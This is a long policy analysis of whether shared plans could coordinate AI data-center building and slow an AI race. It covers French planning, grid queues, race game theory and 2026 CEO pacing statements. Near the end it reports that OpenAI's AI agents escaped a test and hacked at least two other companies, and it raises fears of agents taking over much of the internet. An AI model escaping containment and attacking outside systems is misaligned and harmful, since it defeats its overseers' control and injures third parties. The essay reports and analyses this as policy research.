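A company that had trusted the plan would have been worse off than one that ignored it. If a firm raises its capacity by 25% and its sales rise by only 15%, 8% of its capacity stands idle. British managers had seen governments cut demand to protect the pound before, so it was reasonable for them to wait and see whether this one would do the same. The government had no French-style credit to reward firms that invested early, so the plan depended on managers believing that growth was coming.

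This makes Britain a useful but imperfect test of planning by expectations. Brunner's criticisms of the questionnaire would have applied even if the government had controlled every bank. France also dropped its target in 1958 to deal with a currency crisis, but it devalued quickly and growth returned, while Britain did not devalue for another sixteen months. A decade of rapid growth had also made French firms optimistic. The safest conclusion is that a forecast of expansion won't persuade firms to invest if they expect the government to abandon it at the first crisis.

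### What planning seems to have needed

French planning was most influential when the conditions below held, and it lost influence as several of them disappeared. But one country's success and another's failure can't prove which conditions were essential.

| Condition | France in the early plans | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A proven technology to copy | Yes, mostly foreign | For data centers and power stations, but not for the next generation of models |
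| Scarce capital under state control | Yes | No, though grid connections and power are scarce |
| Markets protected from foreign rivals | Largely | No |
| A few large firms making standard goods | In coal, electricity, steel and cement | A few large firms, and compute is fairly standard, but models aren't |
| A government that sticks to the plan's aims | Usually, except in a currency crisis | Doubtful |
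| Broad agreement on the direction | Yes, expansion | On building more capacity, mostly; on slowing down, no |

The lack of a technology to copy is probably the most serious of these differences. A French steelmaker in 1947 could visit an American mill and see roughly what a modern plant would cost and produce. The commission only had to work out how many plants France needed and in what order to build them. No AI company can visit a laboratory that already has the models it hopes to build in 2029. A company a year behind the leader does have something to copy, but a plan to help it catch up would serve a different purpose from one meant to guide the leaders.

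Data centers are much closer to the industries of the Monnet Plan. Engineers know how to build them and how much electricity they use, and a small number of companies order most of the largest ones. Because electricity is in short supply, governments also have something to offer those companies. Demand is uncertain, and French planners misjudged it even for electricity.

Foreign competition would cause the same trouble as it did in France. An American plan could leave out a foreign developer whose cheaper model takes a large part of the market, just as the French planners' tables left out Italian refrigerators. Companies can also put data centers in other countries. A plan that included several governments might work better, but the six members of the Common Market failed to agree on one, and they trusted each other far more than the United States and China do.

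The French record is least encouraging for people who want a plan to slow AI down. During the Second Plan, French planners tried to hold back the expansion of steel, and by the 1960s they were starting to worry about overexpansion in cars too. But they had little leverage over car companies, which could pay for new factories out of profits or with foreign money. Planners today would have little leverage over the largest AI companies for much the same reason.

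## Coordinating the building of data centers

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of this had little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud business. In January the four companies seemed likely to spend about $640 billion in 2026. By October the figure was $720–740 billion, and they were telling investors to expect more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a total of $1 trillion that year unless the industry seriously slows itself down.

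Profits no longer cover this spending so comfortably. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. They now depend somewhat more on outside money, as the French steelmakers did in 1947, but their lenders are private investors with no plan to promote.

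The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices later partly recovered. The Bank linked such swings to uncertainty about how fast companies will build data centers and how much they will earn from them.

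### Are the companies building too much?

For now, customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. According to *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service 钛媒体, cloud customers were queuing for capacity in October and orders stretched into 2028. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, but blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

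Full order books are weaker evidence than they look. Massé's steelmakers also had plenty of orders just before all the new mills opened. Some of today's largest orders come from AI developers spending investors' money, and could shrink quickly if those investors lost confidence.

The equipment also ages fast. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest goes to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. Companies can therefore hold an empty building until customers arrive more easily than they can hold unused servers, which lose half their useful life in three years. If companies spend $1 trillion in 2027 in the same proportions, the servers and networking equipment will cost $650 billion. To recover that, they will have to earn about $108 billion a year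 from the equipment for six years, beyond the cost of power, staff, buildings and interest.

Efficiency gains make demand for compute even harder to predict. Meta expects its AI agent, Muse, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Whether Meta then needs less compute for Muse depends on how much more people use it.

It is too early to say that the companies are overbuilding. But most of the evidence against overbuilding concerns the shortage in 2026, which could still be followed by a glut in 2028.

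### The grid queue as an accidental plan

A developer that wants to power a large data center usually has to ask a utility for a connection, often years in advance. Grid operators use these requests to forecast demand and decide what to build. They already do part of a planning commission's job by collecting rival companies' plans and adding them up.

Requests to connect data centers to the grid add up to implausible totals. In Texas, the queue for large connections grew from 48 gigawatts in 2023 to 438 in June 2026, when data centers made up almost 90% of it (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August 2026 it had reached 474 gigawatts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*), more than five times the state's record demand for all purposes, 91 gigawatts. Across the Midwest, Mid-Atlantic and South, requests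 from data centers exceed 700 gigawatts, more than ten times what all American data centers are estimated to use.

Most of these data centers will never be built, because developers request power at several sites and build at only one. They do this because a request costs little and an early one may get power first. A company that waits until its project is ready may end up behind a rival that filed a speculative request two years earlier.

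Suppose a developer would make $1 billion from a single data center, and each possible site has a 50% chance of getting power in time. Requesting power at a second site raises the developer's chance of success to 75%, a third raises it to 87.5%, and each further request adds half as much as the one before. If a request costs $100,000, the developer should file thirteen, because even the thirteenth adds about $122,000 to its expected profit. A grid operator that treated every request as a planned data center would prepare for thirteen when the developer wants one. If a request cost $50 million, the developer would stop at four.

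Exelon, which owns several large American utilities, tried something similar. After it demanded more collateral from developers, its pipeline of data center projects shrank by 40%, even though the pipeline had contained only projects that Exelon considered highly probable. Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real ones whose developers couldn't afford the collateral, so the fall probably overstates how many were speculative.

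A planner can't correct the total by assuming that a fixed share of requests, say one in ten, is real. The Texas queue grew tenfold in three years, and the share of serious projects in it must have changed a great deal. Developers who knew about the discount would also have a reason to file more requests.

Most proposed power stations are never built either. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect to American grids, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), an article on an investment site. Developers built only 13% of what joined the queues between 2000 and 2020. A planner trying to match data centers with power stations would therefore have to compare two lists made up largely of projects nobody will build.

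Texas is trying to clean up its list of large projects requesting power. In June 2026 regulators approved a process called Batch Zero for the first group. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had 312 gigawatts of requests from large projects in its queue at the end of September, but it submitted only 45 gigawatts to the new process. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), provisionally accepted 24 of these as base load, including 10 that already had power, and classified the other 21 as studied load.

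On August 3 Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections and ordered an audit of the queue. Developers had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and those who refused could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit covers 250 to 300 projects requesting a total of about 200 gigawatts (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Within a week a growing group of data center operators had committed to Abbott's standards. ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

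French planners mostly dealt with a few firms they knew well, so they rarely had to ask whether a proposed steel mill was a real project. Texas officials have to ask this about proposed data centers, and developers answer because the officials control something they need.

The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion, or about $300 million per gigawatt (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). A gigawatt of AI data centers costs tens of billions of dollars with its chips, so this may be a reasonable price for avoiding large mistakes, although serious developers would pay it as well as speculative ones.

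### How firms respond to rivals' plans

If the audit works and companies learn how much their rivals really intend to build, the news that a rival is building more can either reduce investment or increase it. In the earlier example of four companies and 12 gigawatts, a company would respond to that news by building less, because all four knew what demand would be. Suppose instead that a company expects demand of 12 gigawatts but isn't sure. It plans to build 3, then hears that one of its three rivals is planning 4. If it thinks the rival is just being ambitious, it should cut its own plan to 2. If it thinks the rival has noticed that demand will be 16, it should raise its plan to 4.

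American car makers usually took such news as a sign of strong demand. Starting before 1965, a trade journal published their monthly production plans up to six months ahead, followed by any revisions. In *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, Doyle and Snyder (1999) matched these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995. They estimated how each company changed its plan after seeing its rivals' plans, allowing for its own earlier plan and the season.

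General Motors raised its production plan by 196 cars for every additional 1,000 in Ford's first plan. Ford raised its plan by 32 cars for every 1,000 that General Motors added, and by 86 for every 1,000 that Chrysler added. These responses were small, since Ford was about half the size of General Motors and a 1% increase in its plan therefore went with an increase of about 0.1% in General Motors' plan. But the responses carried through to the number of cars the companies made, even though nobody audited the plans and no company had to keep to them.

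Doyle and Snyder thought it unlikely that the companies were all just reacting to the same economic news, some more slowly than others, because the responses often went both ways. Ford reacted to General Motors and General Motors to Ford, so neither could have been just the slower of the two. Strikes provided another test, because a strike reduces one company's output without indicating a change in how many cars people want. Rivals responded to strikes by making more cars than they had planned, so the car makers apparently could distinguish news about a rival from news about the market.

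But car production is easier to adjust than data center capacity. A company that makes too many cars in March can make fewer in April. Studies of new factories are more relevant, and their results are more mixed.

Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, examined investment in 24 chemical products to see whether firms built early to take market share from their rivals permanently. They found that when one firm invested, its rivals became less likely to expand, but only for a time. Large firms tended to keep their market shares, while smaller firms tended to invest at the same time as their rivals. Building first didn't give a firm a lasting gain in share, but it made rivals less likely to build redundant plants at the same time, so the firms took turns to some extent without a planner.

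Those rivals were reacting to investment, which is harder to fake than an announcement. *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (Christensen and Caves, 1997) followed expansions that firms had announced in eleven North American pulp and paper industries and estimated what made firms abandon them. In the paper's supplementary results, each unexpected project that rivals announced the following year raised the odds of abandonment by about 25%, which would take a 20% chance of abandonment to about 24%. Each such project in the same region raised the odds by about 63%, which would take the chance from 20% to 29%.

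That looks like the coordination Richardson would have hoped for, but it happened only in the less concentrated industries. In the more concentrated ones, unexpected announcements by rivals made firms more likely to finish their projects. Perhaps a few large firms that watch each other closely don't want to be seen backing down. This is discouraging for AI, where Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are building so much of the data center capacity.

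The paper industry's experience can also help a planner judge which announced projects are likely to be abandoned. The odds of abandonment were about 30 times as high for projects without a date as for those with one. Small firms announced a disproportionate number of projects and abandoned more of them. A firm's record of finishing earlier projects was not a statistically significant predictor of whether it would finish the next one.

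In *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman (1987) studied 39 chemical products and found that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered but held back when another established firm expanded. If cloud companies behave the same way, a published plan might lead Amazon to hold back when Microsoft plans to expand but build faster when a new rival does.

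Some properties of compute may also encourage firms to build too early. In *Lumpy Capacity Investment and Disinvestment Dynamics*, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues modeled an industry where firms add capacity in large blocks. Firms were more likely to race to build before rivals when they sold similar products, could recover much of their investment and had capacity that wore out quickly, plausibly because racing costs less if the loser can sell its capacity or wait for it to wear out. Computing power is fairly standard, and chips can be resold and age quickly. Buildings and power lines are much harder to sell or move, so it is less clear whether the model predicts races to build whole data centers.

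Between January and July 2026, all four large American companies raised their expected spending for the year. That fits the pattern among car makers, but each company could also have been responding to its own customers. Nobody seems to have repeated Doyle and Snyder's test on data centers, although someone could start with the quarterly forecasts.

### When coordination rewards building early

A plan can also cause overbuilding if officials use it to decide who may build. Suppose two companies have 6 and 4 gigawatts of data centers, and the government shares out 10 gigawatts of new grid connections in proportion to existing capacity, so the companies will get 6 and 4. If the smaller company rushes to build 2 more gigawatts before the government decides, each will get 5. The larger company can anticipate this, so it has a reason to rush as well.

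Something like this happened in Japan in the 1950s and 1960s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) encouraged steelmakers to agree among themselves on who would build the next blast furnaces, and existing capacity and market share strongly influenced the bargaining. Shares also mattered when demand was weak. In 1965 Sumitomo Metal, which was growing fast, rejected a production quota that it considered unfair, and MITI threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal.

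The Japanese economist Ryutaro Komiya thought that overinvestment was worst in industries where firms made similar products, a single number could measure a firm's capacity, and officials or trade associations used that number as a basis for allocation. Compute already nearly meets the first two conditions, since companies measure data centers in gigawatts. Whether it met the third would depend on how a government designed its plan.

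Petrochemicals are the clearest example. In 1967 MITI ruled that a new plant for ethylene, a basic ingredient of plastics, had to produce at least 300,000 tons a year, three times the minimum it had set two years earlier. Officials expected this to limit building to a few companies. But firms feared falling behind for good if they missed this round, and within about five years there were nine such plants. After the oil shocks cut demand, the industry agreed under a 1983 law to scrap about 36% of its ethylene capacity. The oil shocks caused much of the excess capacity, but the rule had also helped to create more plants than MITI wanted.

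The failure is less obvious in steel. Japan's steel output rose from 22 million tons in 1960 to 119 million in 1973, so mills that looked excessive when firms planned them were often busy a few years later. Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer doubt that MITI had much control over firms' investment. If they are right, the steelmakers might have built about as much without coordination. The Japanese record is therefore better evidence that allocating capacity among firms fails to restrain them than that it causes all their overbuilding.

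China has had a similar problem with data centers. In 2022 its government began a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which designated eight national computing hubs and encouraged companies to build in the west, where land and power are cheap. After ChatGPT set off a rush into AI, local governments and inexperienced companies built far more capacity than customers wanted. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many centers were running at only 20–30% of capacity, and that more than 100 projects had fallen through in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023.

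Some of the new centers were too far from customers for services that need quick responses, and others had chips that were hard to combine. The central government began to examine new projects more strictly and planned to have a national network for selling the spare computing power ready by 2028. By mid-2025, the guidance had influenced where companies built but had not matched supply to demand. Local officials could take credit for opening a data center whether or not anyone used it, and national support for the industry probably encouraged them.

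A limit on capacity can also go wrong, as it did in China's steel industry. Steelmakers that wanted to open new capacity had to close at least as much old capacity. This made even an idle mill valuable, because its owner could trade it for permission to build a new one. The government suspended the scheme in August 2024.

### What a compute plan could contain

A compute plan would be most useful if it showed companies what their rivals were likely to build without assigning anyone a share of the total. Much of this information already exists but is spread across different organizations.

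| What the planner would collect | Who has it now | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power wanted, by site and opening date | Utilities and grid operators | Identify the owner and likely user of each site, and count alternative sites once |
| Data centers under construction | Developers and their lenders | Permits, site visits and satellite images |
| Chips on order | Cloud companies and chipmakers | Compare buyers' figures with sellers' |
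| Share of existing compute in use | Cloud companies | Audits |
| Expected demand | Each company | Compare last year's forecasts with actual sales |

The first line would probably bring the largest gain. A developer could register one project with five possible sites, so that grid operators in different states didn't each prepare for it. A deposit, which the developer would lose if it built nothing, would discourage speculative registrations. The deposit would have to be small enough for new companies to afford, or it would protect the largest companies from competition.

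The share of compute in use would give the earliest sign of a glut, but companies have more reason to hide this figure from investors than any other. Belfield has suggested that auditors of the largest data centers receive regular, anonymized usage reports. One way to check these reports is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with something else. Belfield's purpose is to catch secret training runs, but a planner could use the same reports to see how much compute was idle. The planner could not tell from them whether a busy chip was serving a paying customer or doing work its owner had found to keep it busy.

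A planner would then publish totals by region and year, for projects that had passed the checks and for those that hadn't. Publishing totals would also be legally safer than publishing each company's plan, though a company could still work out a good deal about its rivals from them. The plan should list each company's demand forecast separately, and the planner would need to revise it every few months. If the Texas queue can grow by 36 gigawatts between June and August, an annual plan would often be out of date.

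A planner with too few grid connections to go around could auction them, or give them first to projects that had already paid for land and equipment, though giving those projects priority would still encourage some companies to buy land sooner than they otherwise would. The planner should not ration connections by existing capacity or by the amount requested, since either rule would reward companies for building or asking too early.

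### Less waste or slower AI?

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on data centers and waste a tenth of it on sites that never get power and chips that sit idle. A perfect plan would save them $100 billion. If customer demand limits how much they build, they will keep the money, and AI will grow about as fast as before. If they are short of money, power or chips, they will put the savings into more data centers and get $1 trillion worth of useful compute instead of $900 billion, an increase of about 11%. The second case is closer to the situation in late 2026, because order books are full and suppliers are late.

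Avoiding a glut could slow AI down in one way. A company with thousands of chips that customers don't rent will probably use them to train new models. If a plan persuaded companies to expect less demand, they would buy fewer chips and have less spare capacity for experiments. But a company that wants a more capable model badly enough will buy chips to develop it, whatever the forecast of customer demand.

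Over a longer period, a good plan might even speed AI up. A severe glut could deter lenders from funding data centers for years, and a plan that prevented it would keep them lending. People who want slower AI might then prefer the glut, although it would be an expensive and unpredictable way to slow AI, and compute would be cheap and plentiful in the meantime.

To slow AI with this kind of plan, a government would have to aim for less compute than customers wanted to buy. Companies would no longer have a business reason to follow it, since each could profit by supplying the customers that the others turned away.

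## Whether sharing plans slows an AI race

A forecast of customer demand gives AI companies no reason to build less than customers want, but they might slow down for other reasons. A disaster caused by AI would probably ruin the companies too, and several of their chief executives have said they would prefer a slower pace if their rivals also slowed. Sharing plans can help slow the race only if the companies keep racing because each doubts that the others would slow down.

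### Two games with numbers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race, and score the results in points that cover both profit and safety.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rival paces gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 points by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing earns one point more either way, so learning the rival's plan doesn't change the company's best choice, even if the company fully believes the plan.

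The assurance game differs in one number. Racing alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because the racer fears an accident. Pacing is now the better reply to a rival that paces, and racing is still the better reply to one that races. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, then

value of pacing = 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

value of racing = 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Pacing is better when 1.5*p* is more than 1, meaning *p* is above two-thirds. A company that puts *p* at 50% expects 2 points from pacing and 2.25 from racing, so it races. If a shared plan raises its estimate to 80%, it expects 2.6 from pacing and 2.4 from racing, so it paces.

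Reaching two-thirds gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose there are five, and pacing is worthwhile only if all of them do it. A company that thinks each of its four rivals is 80% likely to pace, independently of the others, puts the chance that all four will at only 41%. To reach two-thirds, it would have to be more than 90% sure of each one. Real companies watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, but doubt about one rival can still keep the others from pacing.

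Information can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company paces itself until it sees the other race, and then races forever. A company that cheats gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that chance has to be at least 71%. Companies therefore need prompt news of what a rival has done, which a published plan doesn't provide. Even prompt news won't deter a company that expects its next model to win the race outright, because it expects no later rounds in which to lose points.

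### Which game AI companies are in

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. The question distinguishes the two games, but saying yes doesn't commit a company to anything, and a company that planned to race alone would also want its rivals to expect a pause.

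In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and argue that the game depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, if either company races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the chance is 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6 points on average, which is still more than the 3 from pacing together. Above 25%, racing alone is worth less than pacing together, and the companies are in an assurance game. At 30%, for example, racing alone is worth 2.8 points.

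Companies that disagree about the danger may therefore have different incentives. One that puts the risk at 10% will race whatever the others promise, and a rival that puts it at 30% will race in response, even though it would have preferred to go slower. Publishing everyone's training schedules would not slow these two companies, but evidence that raised the first company's estimate of the risk might.

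Researchers have also questioned whether the prisoner's dilemma describes competition between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, arguing that its supporters may overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend largely on how much more the winner gains than the loser, which can range from nothing to everything, and on how sure the leading country is that it would win. The leading country has more reason to race if it is confident of winning.

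Evidence about how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. People who always preferred to race would not have responded to their opponents this way. But the participants were not running companies, and this behavior also makes sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

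The companies that take the danger seriously seem closer than they were a few years ago to an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But it is hard to be confident that any of them would slow down while racing remains so profitable.

### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

Even companies that would like to pace may react badly to some kinds of information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winning team with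 a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

The teams also feel some enmity toward each other. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster in three examples, calculated from the model's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
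| Two teams, maximum enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, maximum enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half the enmity, capability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first example, a team that knows nothing about capabilities has no reason to cut corners. Reducing its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but raises its chance of causing a disaster by about the same amount. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows how close its rival is and cuts its safety just far enough to stay ahead. At maximum enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader ahead by 1 or more has no need to reduce its safety, but only a quarter of races in this example have a gap that large.

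Real AI companies know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the first column doesn't describe them. A shared plan would move them from the second column toward the third, which is more dangerous in the first example and safer in the last, where the teams are less hostile and skipping precautions matters more than skill. With five teams, the second and third columns are almost the same.

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a setting called decisiveness determines how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 10.

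In this model, publishing capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut back drastically on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information. This largely explains why their result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who model a maximally decisive race.

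Overestimating a rival can be dangerous too. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany was close to having one. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Franklin Roosevelt, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Small leads in AI haven't decided much so far, because the leading companies have repeatedly overtaken each other, and this counts in favor of disclosure. But if AI systems start to build better AI systems with little human help, a company a few weeks ahead might quickly pull far ahead, and small leads would matter much more. Publishing a ranking of the companies would then be most dangerous, and public demand for one would also be at its highest. The experiment on falling behind also suggests caution, since every company but the first would learn from a ranking that it is behind.

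### Noticing that a rival has sped up

In both of these models, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Real companies can respond, which changes how they can use information. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

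That point may be uncomfortably late. If going further would raise a company's profits at a rate of 20% a year, the companies in the model may carry on until the risk of disaster reaches 20% a year, because they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. Transparency can therefore keep companies from racing forever but still leave them less cautious than the public would like.

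Fudenberg and Koh found that racing until disaster can become self-sustaining if news of a stop travels slowly. They also considered companies that suspect their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, both race to disaster. When it is high, two rational companies almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and neither stops if both wait.

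Another model lets companies slow down and speed up again, which is closer to pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the companies risk a common disaster whenever the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

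- If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), companies can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either pacing or racing can sustain itself.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can sustain itself and permanent racing can't.

Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI, α is 20% a year and β is 10%. The two cutoffs are then annual disaster risks of 5% and 10%. A shared plan could make the most difference when the risk is between these cutoffs, where companies might pace or race depending on what they expect. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of AI's maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, so companies could sustain pacing at a lower level of danger.

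In one of this model's examples, a leader that slows down, wrongly trusting its rival to do the same, gets a payoff only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced. The prospect of even that small loss is enough to make the leader race.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival develops at full speed and catches up, and then they advance together. This suggests that the leading company will find pacing hardest to accept. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader never waits, which is a reason to agree on a pace early.

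Companies can also hide their progress. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and a company keeps new models secret for six months before releasing them. If it races during that time, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. In the middle case above, with risk below the upper cutoff, pacing can last only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through evaluators embedded in their offices.

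These results are in some tension with the earlier ones. To catch a cheat, someone has to know how capable each company's unreleased models are, but sharing that information with close rivals may make them rush. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by publishing only whether each company has kept to the agreed pace. Rivals would then have a reason to trust each other without learning who was ahead.

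### The pacing statements of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, AI companies and their employees publicly told each other that they might be willing to slow down. These statements contained no forecasts or schedules, but they were a partial test of whether shared expectations can slow a race.

In a July letter, AI company staff asked the US government for help with tools to slow AI. The signers wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that outside experts saw credibility as the main problem. The labs wanted a neutral party that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

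OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites Andrew Trask's estimate, based on a count of signatures, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. These shares are small, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing, which would have given a company deciding whether to pace its development good reason to worry.

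The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. That pause didn't depend on what rivals did, which suggests that a frightening accident at a company may slow it down more reliably than a rival's promise.

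On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei said parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
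3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believed that by 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

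His rivals responded the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

| Time in Washington | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei published the essay |
| 11 a.m. | Musk wrote, "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path, though the details needed work |

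Musk's endorsement was probably the most informative, since he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Because the statements were public, each company also knew that the others had seen them. This matters in an assurance game, where a company needs to believe that its rivals expect it to pace itself. But none of the executives said how fast was too fast, or what they would do and when. Berkowitz pointed out that they might not agree on what "slow" meant.

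David Sacks, by then a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was an attempt to capture regulation or influence the election. The test was partly fair, because companies in an assurance game that trusted each other wouldn't need the government's help. But companies that wanted to pace would also fail it if they didn't yet trust each other.

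Donald Trump rejected the idea within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his view that whoever wins with AI wins. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he told reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. He also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said the country's only necessary guardrail was a smart president. This was a serious setback for Amodei's second step, because the French state had brought rivals together and vouched for the plan, while Trump refused when AI rivals asked for something similar.

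Other critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was probably genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions, because Anthropic was still preparing to go public. Altman had just said OpenAI would not go public that year, citing the amount of safety work it had to do.

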